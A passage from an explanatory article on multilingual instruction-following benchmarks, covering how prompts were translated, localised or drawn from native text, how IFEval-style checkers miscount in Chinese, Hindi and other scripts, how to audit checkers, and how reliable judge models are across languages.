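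The native speakers accepted between 440 prompts (Assamese) and all 490 (Malayalam). Only 321 prompts were acceptable in all 14 languages, because speakers of different languages rejected different prompts, with the 239 rejections spread across 169 prompts. Adding a language therefore tends to shrink the common set, even when its translation is good. Each language had only one annotator, so we cannot tell whether a higher acceptance count reflects a better translation or a more lenient annotator.

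### How IndicIFEval built prompts from native texts

For its second half, *IndicIFEval* starts with existing text and creates a prompt that the text could answer. This half covers only the six constraint types that the team found hardest to translate: including a keyword, avoiding one, using one a set number of times, the number of sentences, the number of paragraphs, and the first word.

1. For each language, the team chose about 30 keywords from Sangraha, a large collection of Indian-language text. They used TF-IDF, a score that favours words that are frequent in particular documents but not common everywhere.
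2. They searched the collection for 300–500 passages that already satisfied a constraint, such as containing a keyword exactly twice.
3. They gave each passage and its constraint to Gemini 2.5 Pro, together with one of 16 kinds of task, such as a news article, a poem or an email. Gemini wrote a request that could have led to that passage.
4. A native speaker checked that the prompt made sense, stated its constraint clearly and didn't depend on a missing text.

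One of the resulting Assamese prompts is to write a short report on protests against a bill, using the word for "citizenship" twice. Somebody has already written a passage that does this, so the constraint can be met in natural Assamese. The native speakers kept 257 of 439 Assamese prompts and 409 of 414 Punjabi prompts.

The scores on these prompts look very different from those on the translated ones. Both columns give loose prompt-level accuracy, averaged over the 14 languages.

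| Model | Translated prompts | Prompts from native texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.0% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5 | 88.9% | 75.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.8% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.9% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.3% | 52.7% |

The two sets contain different tasks and constraints, so the columns can't show that one kind of prompt is harder. The order of the models is still suspicious. Llama 3.2 3B is 63 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on the translated prompts but only 1 point behind on the other set. Something besides general instruction-following ability is probably affecting the second column. For example, strong models may write longer answers and so more often use a keyword more times than the prompt allows. Anyone using this half of the benchmark to choose a model should first read a sample of the failures.

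### How Marco-Bench-MIF localised its prompts

Zeng and colleagues began with Google Translate, had professional translators correct the output, and used language models to look for remaining errors. They then localised the prompts by replacing names and places, moving the scenario to a familiar setting, and rephrasing the request in the style of the target language. In their example for India, a story about a child's Thanksgiving becomes one about Diwali. Language models did much of the rewriting, and three of them voted on each result. If most disapproved, a person reviewed it.

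The extent of localisation varied by language. Arabic, Spanish, Malay, Yoruba and Chinese each have a fully localised version and a machine-translated one. For the other 24 non-English languages, the team fully localised only the prompts with a single constraint on format or structure, which make up 109 of the 541, and localised a sample of some other kinds of prompt.

As a final check, one language model answered the prompts and another attributed each failure to a weak model, a faulty prompt or faulty checking code. Human reviewers concentrated on the cases the second model flagged. This process is efficient at finding impossible constraints but less likely to catch a constraint that has become too easy, like the German one above, because passing responses aren't examined.

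### Constraints specific to French, Spanish and Japanese

Dussolle and colleagues had a native speaker of each language on the team, who removed the IFEval constraint types that didn't fit that language. For Japanese, these were the three types about capital letters and the word-count type, which was removed because Japanese doesn't separate words with spaces. The speakers then added new types, five each for Spanish and French and twelve for Japanese, and wrote the checkers. A language model drafted the prompts, and the speakers selected and edited them.

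The table gives strict scores on the new constraints alone.

| Model | Spanish (24 constraints) | French (51) | Japanese (88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 75.0% | 96.1% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.7% | 90.2% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus | 62.5% | 90.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.3% | 80.4% | 55.7% |
| o1-mini | 66.7% | 72.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 54.2% | 78.4% | 54.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 54.2% | 80.4% | 52.3% |
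| GPT-4o mini | 58.3% | 68.6% | 47.7% |

The new constraints changed which model came first in Japanese. On the types shared with IFEval, o1 beat Sonnet by 84.8% to 81.2%. On the Japanese-specific types, Sonnet won by 9 points, which put it ahead overall. The samples are small, and o1's lead amounts to five constraints and Sonnet's to eight. In Spanish, each constraint counts for 4 points, so the best and worst models differ by five constraints.

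Models did well on some of the new instruction types. They always included a Spanish question when told to, added missing accents to French text 98% of the time, and wrote numbers in kanji, the Chinese characters used in Japanese, 91% of the time. They did badly when they had to control individual characters throughout an answer. They succeeded 15% of the time at adding furigana, the small phonetic guides to kanji, and 16% of the time at using the Spanish letter ü a set number of times. In one French prompt, the user asked which hormone declines at menopause and forbade the character "œ". GPT-4o answered "l'œstrogène", although it could have written "oe" as two letters.

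Dussolle and colleagues suggest testing whether the problem arises because models read text in chunks of several characters rather than one character at a time.

A constraint can be specific to a language without being something its speakers would ask for. A teacher might well want furigana in a text for children, but few people need an essay on mobile phones to contain exactly nine words with ñ. Few would ask for a text without katakana either, since Japanese uses that script for most foreign names. When o1 was asked to describe an African instrument without katakana, it put the instrument's name in another script but wrote "Africa" in the usual katakana. Dussolle and colleagues offer the alternative spelling 阿弗利加, which modern readers rarely see. They acknowledge that some constraints are unnatural and defend them as a way to find models' weaknesses.

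### Do machine-translated prompts understate accuracy?

The abstract of the published Marco-Bench-MIF paper says that machine-translated data understates accuracy by 7–22% compared with localised data. *IndicIFEval* repeats the figure. Zeng and colleagues' detailed results give it little support. These are the averages over 25 models in the five languages that have both versions:

| Language | Localised, prompt-level | Machine-translated, prompt-level | Difference | Difference, instruction-level |
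|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 51.29% | 48.77% | +2.5 points | +1.9 points |
| Yoruba | 22.13% | 19.77% | +2.4 points | +2.1 points |
| Chinese | 55.24% | 53.60% | +1.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Malay | 56.31% | 57.36% | −1.1 points | −1.0 points |
| Spanish | 63.27% | 64.58% | −1.3 points | +7.8 points |

At the prompt level, models scored less than 1 point higher on localised prompts on average, and in Malay and Spanish they scored lower. The figure of 7 in the abstract may come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 7.1 points higher on localised Yoruba prompts. The largest gap for any model in any of the five languages is 10.4 points at the prompt level and 17.1 at the instruction level, so none reaches 22 points.

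The claim fits the results only slightly better if it is read as a relative difference. The machine-translated average for Yoruba is 11% below the localised one, which is within the claimed range. The gap is 5% for Arabic and 3% for Chinese, and for Malay and Spanish the machine-translated average is still higher than the localised one.

The instruction-level result for Spanish, which seems to be the best evidence for the claim, is probably an artefact. On the localised Spanish prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 18.2% of prompts (about 98 of 541) but only 7.8% of constraints. Each failed prompt contains at least one failed constraint, so the test would need at least about 1,250 constraints for both figures to be right. IFEval has 834, and the machine-translated Spanish scores are consistent with that number. The localised version probably counts an extra, easy constraint on each prompt, such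 as answering in Spanish. That would raise instruction-level accuracy even if models followed the original constraints no better.

The Yoruba average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Localised Yoruba | Machine-translated Yoruba | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 31.7% | 21.3% | +10.4 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.5% | 48.4% | +7.1 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53.3% | 53.4% | −0.1 points |
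| GPT-4o mini | 44.9% | 48.5% | −3.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 56.9% | −5.1 points |

The four models that scored above 40% in Yoruba did equally well, on average, on the localised and machine-translated prompts. Most of the others scored below 20% on both. The choice of version also changes whether Claude or GPT-4o scores higher. Claude leads by nearly 4 points on the localised prompts and trails by more than 8 on the machine-translated ones.

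These figures support the narrower conclusion that the method of translation can change one model's score by several points and reorder the models. They don't show that machine translation lowers scores in general, or even that translation errors caused the differences. Localisation changed the prompts' topics as well as their wording, and some topics may be easier. With 541 prompts, chance can also move a model's score by about 2 points. Averaging over 25 models doesn't remove all of that error, because every model answered the same prompts.

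A test in Greek shows how machine translation can favour particular models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares a base model with three finetuned versions of it on school mathematics problems. The base model scored 95.6% on 250 problems translated by people and 90.7% on machine-translated ones. The finetuned versions scored 1–3 points higher on the machine-translated problems than on the human-translated ones. As a result, the base model outscored all three on the human translations but scored lower than two of them on the machine translations.

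The paper's explanation is that the translations and the finetuning data came from the same family of commercial models, so the finetuned versions had learned that family's style of Greek. Searching the training data for test questions would have missed this, because the questions were new. The same thing could happen in an instruction-following test, and a few hundred human-translated prompts would be a cheap way to detect it.

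### Choosing between parallel and native prompts

Parallel prompts allow comparison between languages, but they narrow the test. The 321 prompts that *IndicIFEval* can compare across languages are those kept in all 14 languages after translation, so they probably favour constraints that translate easily. They also reflect what an English-language research team thought worth asking. Localising prompts makes them somewhat less comparable, because writing a story about Diwali isn't quite the same task as writing one about Thanksgiving.

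Native prompts are better for choosing a model for speakers of one language, provided the prompts resemble what those speakers ask for. The prompts in *IndicIFEval* and M-IFEval meet this condition only partly, because language models wrote or drafted the requests in both. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, a Russian company came closer by extracting constraints from requests sent to its own platform. About a third of the sampled requests yielded constraints that a program could reliably check, giving 1,000 prompts with about 1,800 checkers.

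Many of these constraints concern the contents of JSON output, such as which fields it must contain and the allowed values and length of each. IFEval checks only that the JSON is valid, and only 17 of its 834 constraints do even that. A model could therefore do well on a translated IFEval and still fail at much of what this company needs. However, more than half of the company's requests were classification tasks, so its test would poorly predict how well a model performs as a consumer chatbot.

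Combining existing translations can also make scores harder to compare across languages. Sant and colleagues assembled European-IFEval from the best available version of the test in each of 50 languages. Ten came from native speakers or professional translators and ten from Marco-Bench-MIF, while a language model translated and localised the other 30. People had checked the prompts for 17 of the 21 languages with the most training text, but for none of the 14 with the least. If models score lower in Friulian than in French, part of the difference may come from the translation. Researchers could estimate that part by machine-translating the test into languages such as French, which already have a checked version, and comparing models' scores on the two versions.

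## Making the checkers correct in each language

A checker written for English text can score an answer incorrectly even when the prompt is well translated. The error may go unnoticed because the checker still returns a result. Such a checker may reject answers that comply or accept answers that don't, and IFEval's released code contains examples of both.

### Counting words

IFEval's word counter treats each unbroken run of letters and digits as one word. Its test file, *instructions util test*, checks the counter on English text, including a case where "Hyphenated-word" counts as two words.

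Chinese is written without spaces between words, so the counter splits text mostly at punctuation marks. It counts 我喜欢喝茶，也喜欢喝咖啡。 ("I like tea, and I also like coffee") as two words. An ordinary Chinese essay would fail a 300-word minimum and pass almost any upper limit.

The counter also fails on Hindi, even though Hindi puts spaces between words. Python's pattern for a word character leaves out the signs that Hindi's script, Devanagari, uses for vowels after a consonant, so the counter splits words at those signs. It counts seven words in मैं हिन्दी बोलता हूँ ("I speak Hindi"), which has four. Hindi answers that are too short can therefore pass a minimum length check, and answers within the maximum can fail a maximum length check.

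Comparing scores on minimum-length and maximum-length constraints can reveal these errors. A faulty counter makes one type look very easy and the other very hard, but an average over all length constraints can hide this.

How to correct a checker depends on the script. *IndicIFEval* replaced IFEval's counting tools with the Indic NLP Library, which splits Indian-language text into words and sentences. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese and English test for models that read images, counts characters in Chinese and treats a run of digits as one character. Switching from words to characters also means changing the number in the prompt, because 300 Chinese characters make a shorter text than 300 English words. Dussolle and colleagues avoided this problem in Japanese by dropping word counts.

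### Finding the ends of sentences

IFEval counts sentences with Punkt, a sentence splitter from the Python toolkit NLTK. Punkt learns a language's abbreviations and typical sentence openings from sample text, and it needs training on the target language before use (Willy, Bird and colleagues, *Source code for nltk.tokenize.punkt*). IFEval loads the English version.

That version looks for full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. Most Hindi sentences end with a vertical bar (।) and most Chinese ones with a small circle (。), so this version may count a paragraph of five statements as one sentence. Marathi uses the same script as Hindi but usually ends sentences with a full stop, so a checker that fails in Hindi may work in Marathi. In German, an English-trained splitter may treat the full stop in an abbreviation such as "bzw." as the end of a sentence.

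If models nearly always pass upper limits and fail lower ones, the checker is probably undercounting, as with Chinese word counts. Adding the language's own punctuation to the checker fixes most cases. Xiao and colleagues wrote separate rules for Chinese and English.

This repair won't work for Thai and Lao, which have no sentence-ending punctuation. *Multilingual Open Text Release 1* (2022), a collection of news in 44 languages, provides sentence breaks only for languages in which its compilers could find them reliably. A Thai version of IFEval could similarly drop the sentence counts and keep the paragraph counts, which depend on layout.

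### Commas, quotation marks and capital letters

IFEval's no-comma checker searches for the English comma. The Chinese comma (，) and the Arabic comma (،) are different characters, so a Chinese answer full of commas passes, and models score close to 100% on a constraint they may not be following.

The quotation checker makes the opposite error. It requires a straight double quotation mark at each end of the response, so models fail the check when they follow local typography and use « » in French or „ “ in German.

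For XIH-Bench, Moon and colleagues changed both checkers to recognise the commas and quotation marks of all six languages. They also removed constraint types tied to English words, capital letters or the English alphabet.

IFEval's checkers for all capitals and all lowercase also require a language detector to identify the response as English. If a team translates the prompts into French but keeps this code, a French answer written entirely in capitals fails. A score near zero on both instruction types in a language that has capitals suggests this error. Dussolle and colleagues used checkers adapted by native speakers and found that models did well on both types in French and Spanish.

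### Matching keywords that change form

In many languages, a word's ending changes according to its role in the sentence. The Russian for "book" is книга, but in "I am reading a book" it becomes книгу. IFEval's checkers for required and banned words search for the exact string, so a response that contains only книгу wrongly fails when книга is required and wrongly passes when книга is banned.

The check for banned words can also fail in Hindi. The checker looks for the word with a boundary on each side, and Python places a boundary only where a word character meets a non-word character. The word पानी ("water") ends in a vowel sign, which Python doesn't treat as a word character, so there is no boundary between it and the following space. The checker therefore misses the word, and a response that uses it can still pass.

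*IndicIFEval* reports the pattern these errors would produce. Every model family was good at avoiding keywords, but models struggled to include them. The paper attributes this to models having trouble producing the exact form required. That may be right, but the paper describes changing IFEval's code for counting words, sentences and paragraphs, not for matching keywords. If the team kept the original matching code, part of the difference comes from the checkers. Having native speakers label a sample of the keyword responses would show how much.

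Before repairing the code, a team has to decide whether an inflected form counts as the keyword. If it does, the checker needs a list of accepted forms or a lemmatiser, a tool that reduces words to their dictionary form. If it doesn't, the team should state in the prompt that the exact form is required. *Logical AI OS* (2026) describes checkers for Chinese and English responses that accept inflected forms of English words and treat Traditional and Simplified versions of a Chinese character as the same. The same rule should apply to required and banned words, and in every language being compared.

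### Checking the response language

*Merge and Conquer* (Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues, 2026) tested models in Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish, adapting IFEval's code and settings for each language. It left out the items that constrain the response language, about 5% of the test, because the four versions differed on them. This makes the four scores easier to compare with each other but harder to compare with published scores on the full test.

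Language detectors also make mistakes, especially with mixed text. In *Got Compute, but No Data*, the detector classified 22 of a Finnish model's responses as not Finnish. The team read them and found that 19 were Finnish mixed with other languages, such as English and German. The mixing was common when the prompt asked for JSON or XML. A detector that gives each response a single label can't distinguish these mixed responses from ones entirely in English, which would probably bother a Finnish user more.

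### How checker errors change gaps and gains

Let $p$ be the true share of constraints that a model meets and $q$ the share that the checker passes. Let $\alpha$ be the share of compliant responses that the checker wrongly rejects, and $\beta$ the share of non-compliant ones that it wrongly accepts. Then

$$q=p(1-\alpha)+(1-p)\beta$$

The figures below are invented. In each language the model truly meets 80% of constraints before some further training and 90% after it.

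| Language | Wrongly rejected | Wrongly accepted | Score before | Score after | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0% | 78.4% | 88.2% | 9.8 points |
| B | 15% | 0% | 68.0% | 76.5% | 8.5 points |
| C | 5% | 20% | 80.0% | 87.5% | 7.5 points |

Before training, the model appears 10.4 points worse in language B than in language A, although it behaves equally well in both. Training also appears to help less in B, although the true gain is 10 points in each language. In language C, the two kinds of error cancel out, so the score before training is exactly right, but the apparent gain is still only three quarters of the true gain. In general, the apparent gain is the true gain multiplied by $1-\alpha-\beta$.

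This assumes the error rates stay the same, but training can change them. Suppose that in language B the model learns to use straight quotation marks and dictionary forms of keywords, and wrongful rejections fall from 15% to 5%. The model's score rises from 68% to 76% even if its true compliance stays at 80%, so the error rates need to be measured both before and after training.

Prompt-level accuracy compounds checker errors because a response must pass every check. If a response meets three constraints and the checkers err independently, it passes all three checks 94% of the time in language A and 61% in language B.

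A rejection rate of 15% is plausible for a program that nobody has audited. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the programs that grade responses in RLVR, reports that rule-based checkers reject on average 7–14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42–65% in general science. The mathematics checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but instruction-following checkers may do so more often, as the comma example shows.

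### Auditing a checker

Before running any model, a native speaker can write one response that should pass and one that should fail for each constraint type. This takes a few hours and catches errors such as the Chinese comma. Subtler errors only appear in real responses, which need an audit:

1. **Agree on conventions.** Decide in writing what counts as a word, whether inflected forms match and whether an English opening line makes a Finnish answer non-Finnish. In *Logical AI OS*, two auditors initially disagreed on 27 items, mostly over a few conventions of this kind. One auditor changed 8 verdicts after reading the other's reasons. The two agreed on the remaining 19 once the author had set general rules.
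2. **Sample passes and failures separately.** For each language and model, draw perhaps 200 constraints that the checker passed and 200 that it failed, at random. Looking only at failures would never reveal a checker that is too lenient.
3. **Have native speakers label them.** They should judge whether the response meets the constraint, without seeing the checker's verdict. Two people per language are better than one, because their disagreements show where the conventions are unclear.
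4. **Estimate true compliance and both error rates.** Let $a$ be the share of sampled passes that really comply, and $b$ the share of sampled failures that really comply. Then

$$\hat p=qa+(1-q)b,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{(1-q)b}{\hat p},\qquad \hat\beta=\frac{q(1-a)}{1-\hat p}$$

Suppose the checker in language B passes 68% of responses. The native speakers find that all 200 sampled passes comply, as do 75 (37.5%) of the 200 sampled failures. Estimated compliance is then 0.68 × 1 + 0.32 × 0.375, or 80%. The checker wrongly rejected an estimated 12% of all responses, which is 15% of those that complied.

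The 37.5% and the 15% are easy to confuse. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% of which were correct. That figure corresponds to $b$, and calculating the rate of wrongful rejection from it would also require knowing how many responses passed.

With 200 labelled failures, chance could move the corrected score of 80% by about 2 points in either direction. Even if no errors are found among 200 passes, up to about 1.5% of all passes could be wrong, which would lower the score by 1 point. Confirming a gap of 2 or 3 points between languages would need a larger audit.

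5. **Repair the code and check what changed.** Group the errors by constraint type, fix the common ones and rerun the checkers on the saved responses. *Logical AI OS* then audited 86 items whose verdicts had changed, and found one more fault. The word matcher was counting words in sentences where the model was only talking about the constraint, as when a response ends "I have avoided the word 'steel'."
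6. **Freeze the checker and correct for what remains.** Draw a fresh sample to estimate the remaining error rates, because the repairs will look too successful on the examples that prompted them. For a later run with similar responses, the corrected score is

$$\hat p=\frac{q-\hat\beta}{1-\hat\alpha-\hat\beta}$$

With a score of 76.5% and the error rates from language B, this gives 0.765/0.85, or 90%. The formula becomes unstable when the two error rates add up to nearly 1, and it can't be trusted for a model whose style differs much from that of the audited one. It applies to scores on individual constraints. To correct prompt-level accuracy, the native speakers have to label whether each response meets every constraint. The published result should give the raw score, the corrected score and the exact version and settings of the checker. *Checking the Checkers* reports that two configurations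 of a single library disagreed on half of a set of equivalent answers.

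## Using a judge model where no program can check

Benchmarks usually rely on a judge model to score constraints on tone, content or situation. A judge makes errors too, and these may be more common in some languages or favour some languages over others.

### Three ways to score a response

Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of tides in a cheerful tone, told by a ship's captain.

A judge can answer a list of yes/no questions about the response, such as "Is the tone cheerful?" and "Is the narrator a ship's captain?" The share of yes answers works like instruction-level accuracy, and the individual answers show which constraints failed. This method doesn't measure degree, because a faintly cheerful response and a very cheerful one both get a yes. It also misses anything not on the list.

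A direct grade is a single number for the whole response, often from 1 to 5. It can reflect how fully the response follows the instructions and how good it is overall, but a reader can't tell from a 3 whether the problem was the tone, the captain or the facts about tides. Comparing grades across languages also assumes that a 3 in Hindi means the same as a 3 in English.

In a comparison, the judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. The result over many prompts is a win rate:

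$$\text{win rate}=\frac{\text{wins}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

A win rate depends on the opponent. If a model beats the same opponent 60% of the time in Hindi and 50% in English, the opponent may be worse at Hindi. A model can also win without meeting any of the constraints, as long as the other response is worse. Papers on preference training often report win rates against the model as it was before training, which has the same limitation.

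### How XIFBench was built

*XIFBench* uses yes/no questions, which it calls requirements. The team began with prompts from three existing English test sets and kept 93 that were clear and didn't depend on features of English. GPT-4o proposed extra constraints for each, and the team combined these into five harder versions with one to five added constraints. With the originals, this makes 558 prompts. The constraints fall into five categories, illustrated here with the paper's examples for a question about whether food dropped on the floor is safe for five seconds:

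| Category | Example of an added constraint |
|---|---|
| Content | Discuss scientific research on the rule |
| Style | Keep a neutral tone |
| Situation | Answer as a parent explaining it to a child |
| Format | Present the answer as a list of frequently asked questions |
| Numerical | Use at most two sentences per section |

GPT-4o then split each prompt into requirements, about 4.7 on average. Two people checked 60 of the prompts and found the list complete for 93% of them.

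Google Translate produced the Chinese, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili prompts, but the requirements stayed in English. For a Swahili response, the judge (also GPT-4o) receives the Swahili prompt, the original English prompt and the English requirements, then writes brief notes and a yes or no for each requirement. Because every language has the same criteria, differences in scores between languages can't come from mistranslated criteria. They can still come from mistranslated prompts. If the Swahili prompt lost the word "cheerful", for example, the judge would still check whether the response's tone was cheerful.

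To look for such losses, the team had GPT-4o rate from 1 to 5 how well each requirement matched the translated prompt, using a translation back into English as an aid. It rated 0.3% of the matches below 3 in Chinese, 0.6% in Russian and Hindi, 1.2% in Swahili and 1.4% in Arabic. These figures are low, but the annotators included no native speakers of Russian, Hindi, Swahili or Arabic, and a model that misreads Swahili may also miss errors in it.

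### How often people agreed with XIFBench's judge

The team compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human verdicts on 60 responses per language. It also tried direct grading from 1 to 10, counting any response graded above 5 as meeting every requirement.

| Agreement with people | English | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no requirements in English | 95.8% | 96.8% | 95.1% | 93.0% | 95.4% | 92.3% |
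| Direct grade | 70.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 55.0% | 56.7% | 70.0% |

The table probably makes the yes/no method look better than it is. The annotators saw GPT-4o's notes and decided whether they agreed with its verdicts, which makes agreement more likely than if they had labelled independently. The cut-off of 5 is also a harsh test of direct grading, since a judge could reasonably give 7 out of 10 to a response that misses one requirement. The figure for direct grades in Swahili is high because two of the three models were so bad at Swahili that the judge and the annotators both failed most of those models' responses.

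The final version of *XIFBench* includes a fairer comparison, according to a summary on the website Paper Notes. When the team translated the yes/no requirements into the language of the response, average agreement was 88.5%, compared with 94.7% for English requirements. Agreement fell most for Hindi, by about 11 points.

### What XIFBench found

The table gives the share of requirements that each model met. The last row gives the share of prompts for which a model met every requirement, which corresponds to prompt-level accuracy. After English, the languages run from the lowest average to the highest.

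| Model | English | Swahili | Hindi | Arabic | Chinese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.6% | 90.8% | 92.8% | 90.8% | 92.5% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.3% | 89.5% | 92.0% | 91.9% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.1% | 74.5% | 76.1% | 75.9% | 81.3% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.7% | 73.4% | 80.9% | 76.4% | 83.4% | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 90.5% | 40.9% | 82.3% | 85.4% | 89.1% | 89.2% |
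| Qwen2.5 14B | 89.7% | 23.5% | 70.0% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 87.8% |
| GLM-4 9B | 86.4% | 25.6% | 71.3% | 78.6% | 87.2% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.6% | 38.6% | 66.8% | 63.2% | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8% | 10.0% | 59.6% | 77.1% | 87.4% | 83.3% |
| Average | 90.0% | 51.9% | 76.9% | 80.2% | 86.8% | 86.9% |
| Average, every requirement met | 66.6% | 26.7% | 44.4% | 49.9% | 59.6% | 60.9% |

The gap between the best and worst models is 7 points in English and 81 in Swahili. Judge error could not plausibly explain Qwen2.5 7B's fall from 87.8% in English to 10.0% in Swahili, but it could create gaps as small as those at the top of the table, or hide bigger ones. GPT-4o scores 2.8 points lower in Swahili than in English, and its verdicts as a judge differ from people's on 4.2% of requirements in English and 7.7% in Swahili.

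The paper compares the five categories for three of the models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did almost equally well on all five in every language. In languages with fewer resources, Qwen2.5 72B and GLM-4 9B lost the most on style and situation, less on content, and the least on format and numerical constraints. IFEval and its translations consist mostly of constraints on format, length and wording, so they may understate the language gap of weaker models. Some of the drop could also come from the judge, because tone in Swahili is probably harder for GPT-4o to assess than layout.

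Adding constraints lowered the share of fully compliant responses in every language, and the share fell slightly faster in languages with fewer resources. Culturally specific prompts, such as ones that mention YouTube, made only a small difference to the gap between languages.

*XIFBench* also leaves numerical constraints to the judge. Harada and colleagues found that GPT-4o approved far too many responses in their experiment, so anyone reusing the benchmark should write programs to check the requirements that only involve counting.

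### How MaXIFE combines programs and judges

In MaXIFE, Liu and colleagues use programs to check 32 of the 47 constraint types, including keywords, length, punctuation and emoji, with adjustments for features such as Bengali numerals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges the other 15, which cover style, tone, content (such as including three jokes) and switching between languages.

MaXIFE scores each constraint from 0 to 1, with partial credit for some types. The "loose" score is the average of these scores, and the "strict" score is the average after counting every score below 1 as 0. For example, four constraints scored 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0 give 50% loose and 25% strict. IFEval defines both terms differently, so loose scores on the two benchmarks can't be compared.

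These are the loose scores, averaged over groups of languages that the team classed by their resources:

| Model | High (7 languages) | Medium (8) | Low (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.9% | 82.5% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.5% | 82.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.1% | 76.6% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 76.9% | 72.3% | 65.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68.2% | 58.7% | 31.5% |

Averaged over the five models in MaXIFE, scores were highest in Swedish (81.4%), just ahead of English (79.7%), and lowest in Quechua (46.5%). Across languages, the models did well on style and tone and worse on punctuation and repetition. Style was among the weak points in *XIFBench*, but the drop there came from the two weaker models, and MaXIFE tested only commercial models.

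Human graders agreed with Claude's verdicts 97.3% of the time in high-resource languages, 95.2% in medium-resource ones and 94.6% in low-resource ones. These figures are weaker evidence of Claude's accuracy than they appear, because GPT-4o scored above 95% on style, tone and content in English. A judge that approved every one of those responses would also agree with human graders about 95% of the time.

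Each benchmark also uses a judge from the same family as one of the models it tests. GPT-4o was the judge in XIFBench, where it beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 12 points on average. Claude judged part of MaXIFE and came out 1 point ahead on that benchmark. This is weak evidence of favouritism, since Gemini matched GPT-4o on XIFBench and Claude's lead on MaXIFE disappears when Quechua is excluded, but nobody can rule favouritism out without a second judge.

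### The judge's own language gap

A judge may grade the same content differently in different languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a set of prompts and responses that professionals had translated from English into 22 languages. Four judge models graded them from 1 to 5. Average grades differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. GPT-4.1 mini, tested on two parts of the set, showed gaps of 0.55 and 0.63 points.

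Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher grades. This can hide a real gap between languages. If a model's Hindi answers deserve half a point less than its French ones, but the judge grades Hindi half a point more leniently, the averages will be equal.

The judges received their grading instructions in the language of each response, so the instructions might have caused some of the shift. They can't be the whole explanation, because four reward models that received no grading instructions showed a similar pattern. Zhou, Resck and colleagues suggest that models grade more generously when they are less certain about a text. Scores were higher when uncertainty was higher, but language still predicted the score after the team controlled for uncertainty.

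Comparing two responses in the same language largely avoids this problem, because any shift in the judge's scores for that language affects both. Testing a judge only on such comparisons therefore won't reveal the problem. Reward models in this study often picked the better response more than 90% of the time, yet when the same pass mark was used for every language, acceptance rates differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages.

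Comparisons have a language gap of their own. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, used 419 pairs of responses in which one objectively follows the instruction better. GPT-4.1 mini translated the pairs into Chinese, keeping their mistakes, and four judges saw both versions. Counting a tie as half right, the results were:

| Judge | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese | Verdicts that changed |
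|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 11.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 14.4% |

When Yin showed the judges a good English answer beside its Chinese translation, they usually declared a tie, and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often, so they weren't simply biased towards English. Translation errors may have changed some verdicts. Rewording the English might also have changed some, but the experiment didn't test this. The loss of accuracy still matters when comparing win rates, because a less accurate judge usually pulls them towards 50%.

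### Whether to translate the grading instructions

The agreement figures for XIFBench favour English requirements. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, studied the same choice for direct grades in English, Spanish and Basque. They trained 8-billion-parameter judges on translations of an English collection of 100,000 graded responses. They translated everything in one version, but only the prompt and the response in the other, leaving the grading instructions in English.

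They first tested the judges on RECON, a set of 500 responses that GPT-4o wrote to deserve particular grades from 1 to 5. Judges did better when the grading instructions at test time were in English, whichever version they had trained on. With English instructions at test time, judges also trained with English instructions reached a correlation of 0.73 with the intended grades, and those trained on full translations reached 0.56.

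The advantage was much less clear on FLASK, a set of 2,000 responses graded by people and unlike the training data. Training with English instructions and testing with translated ones gave the worst correlation, but the other combinations differed little. English instructions at test time still reduced the mean squared error, from 3.46 to 2.96 for judges trained on full translations and from 5.31 to 4.42 for the others. Even the lowest of these errors is equivalent to being off by about 1.7 points on a five-point scale, so none of these judges was fit for use on FLASK.

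Larger models did better without special training. The table gives the correlations for GPT-5.2 and for Latxa 70B, a Llama model adapted to Basque, before and after training as a judge.

| Judge | Test | English | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | RECON | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | FLASK | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Latxa 70B, before training | RECON | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Latxa 70B, before training | FLASK | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
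| Latxa 70B, after training | RECON | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Latxa 70B, after training | FLASK | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

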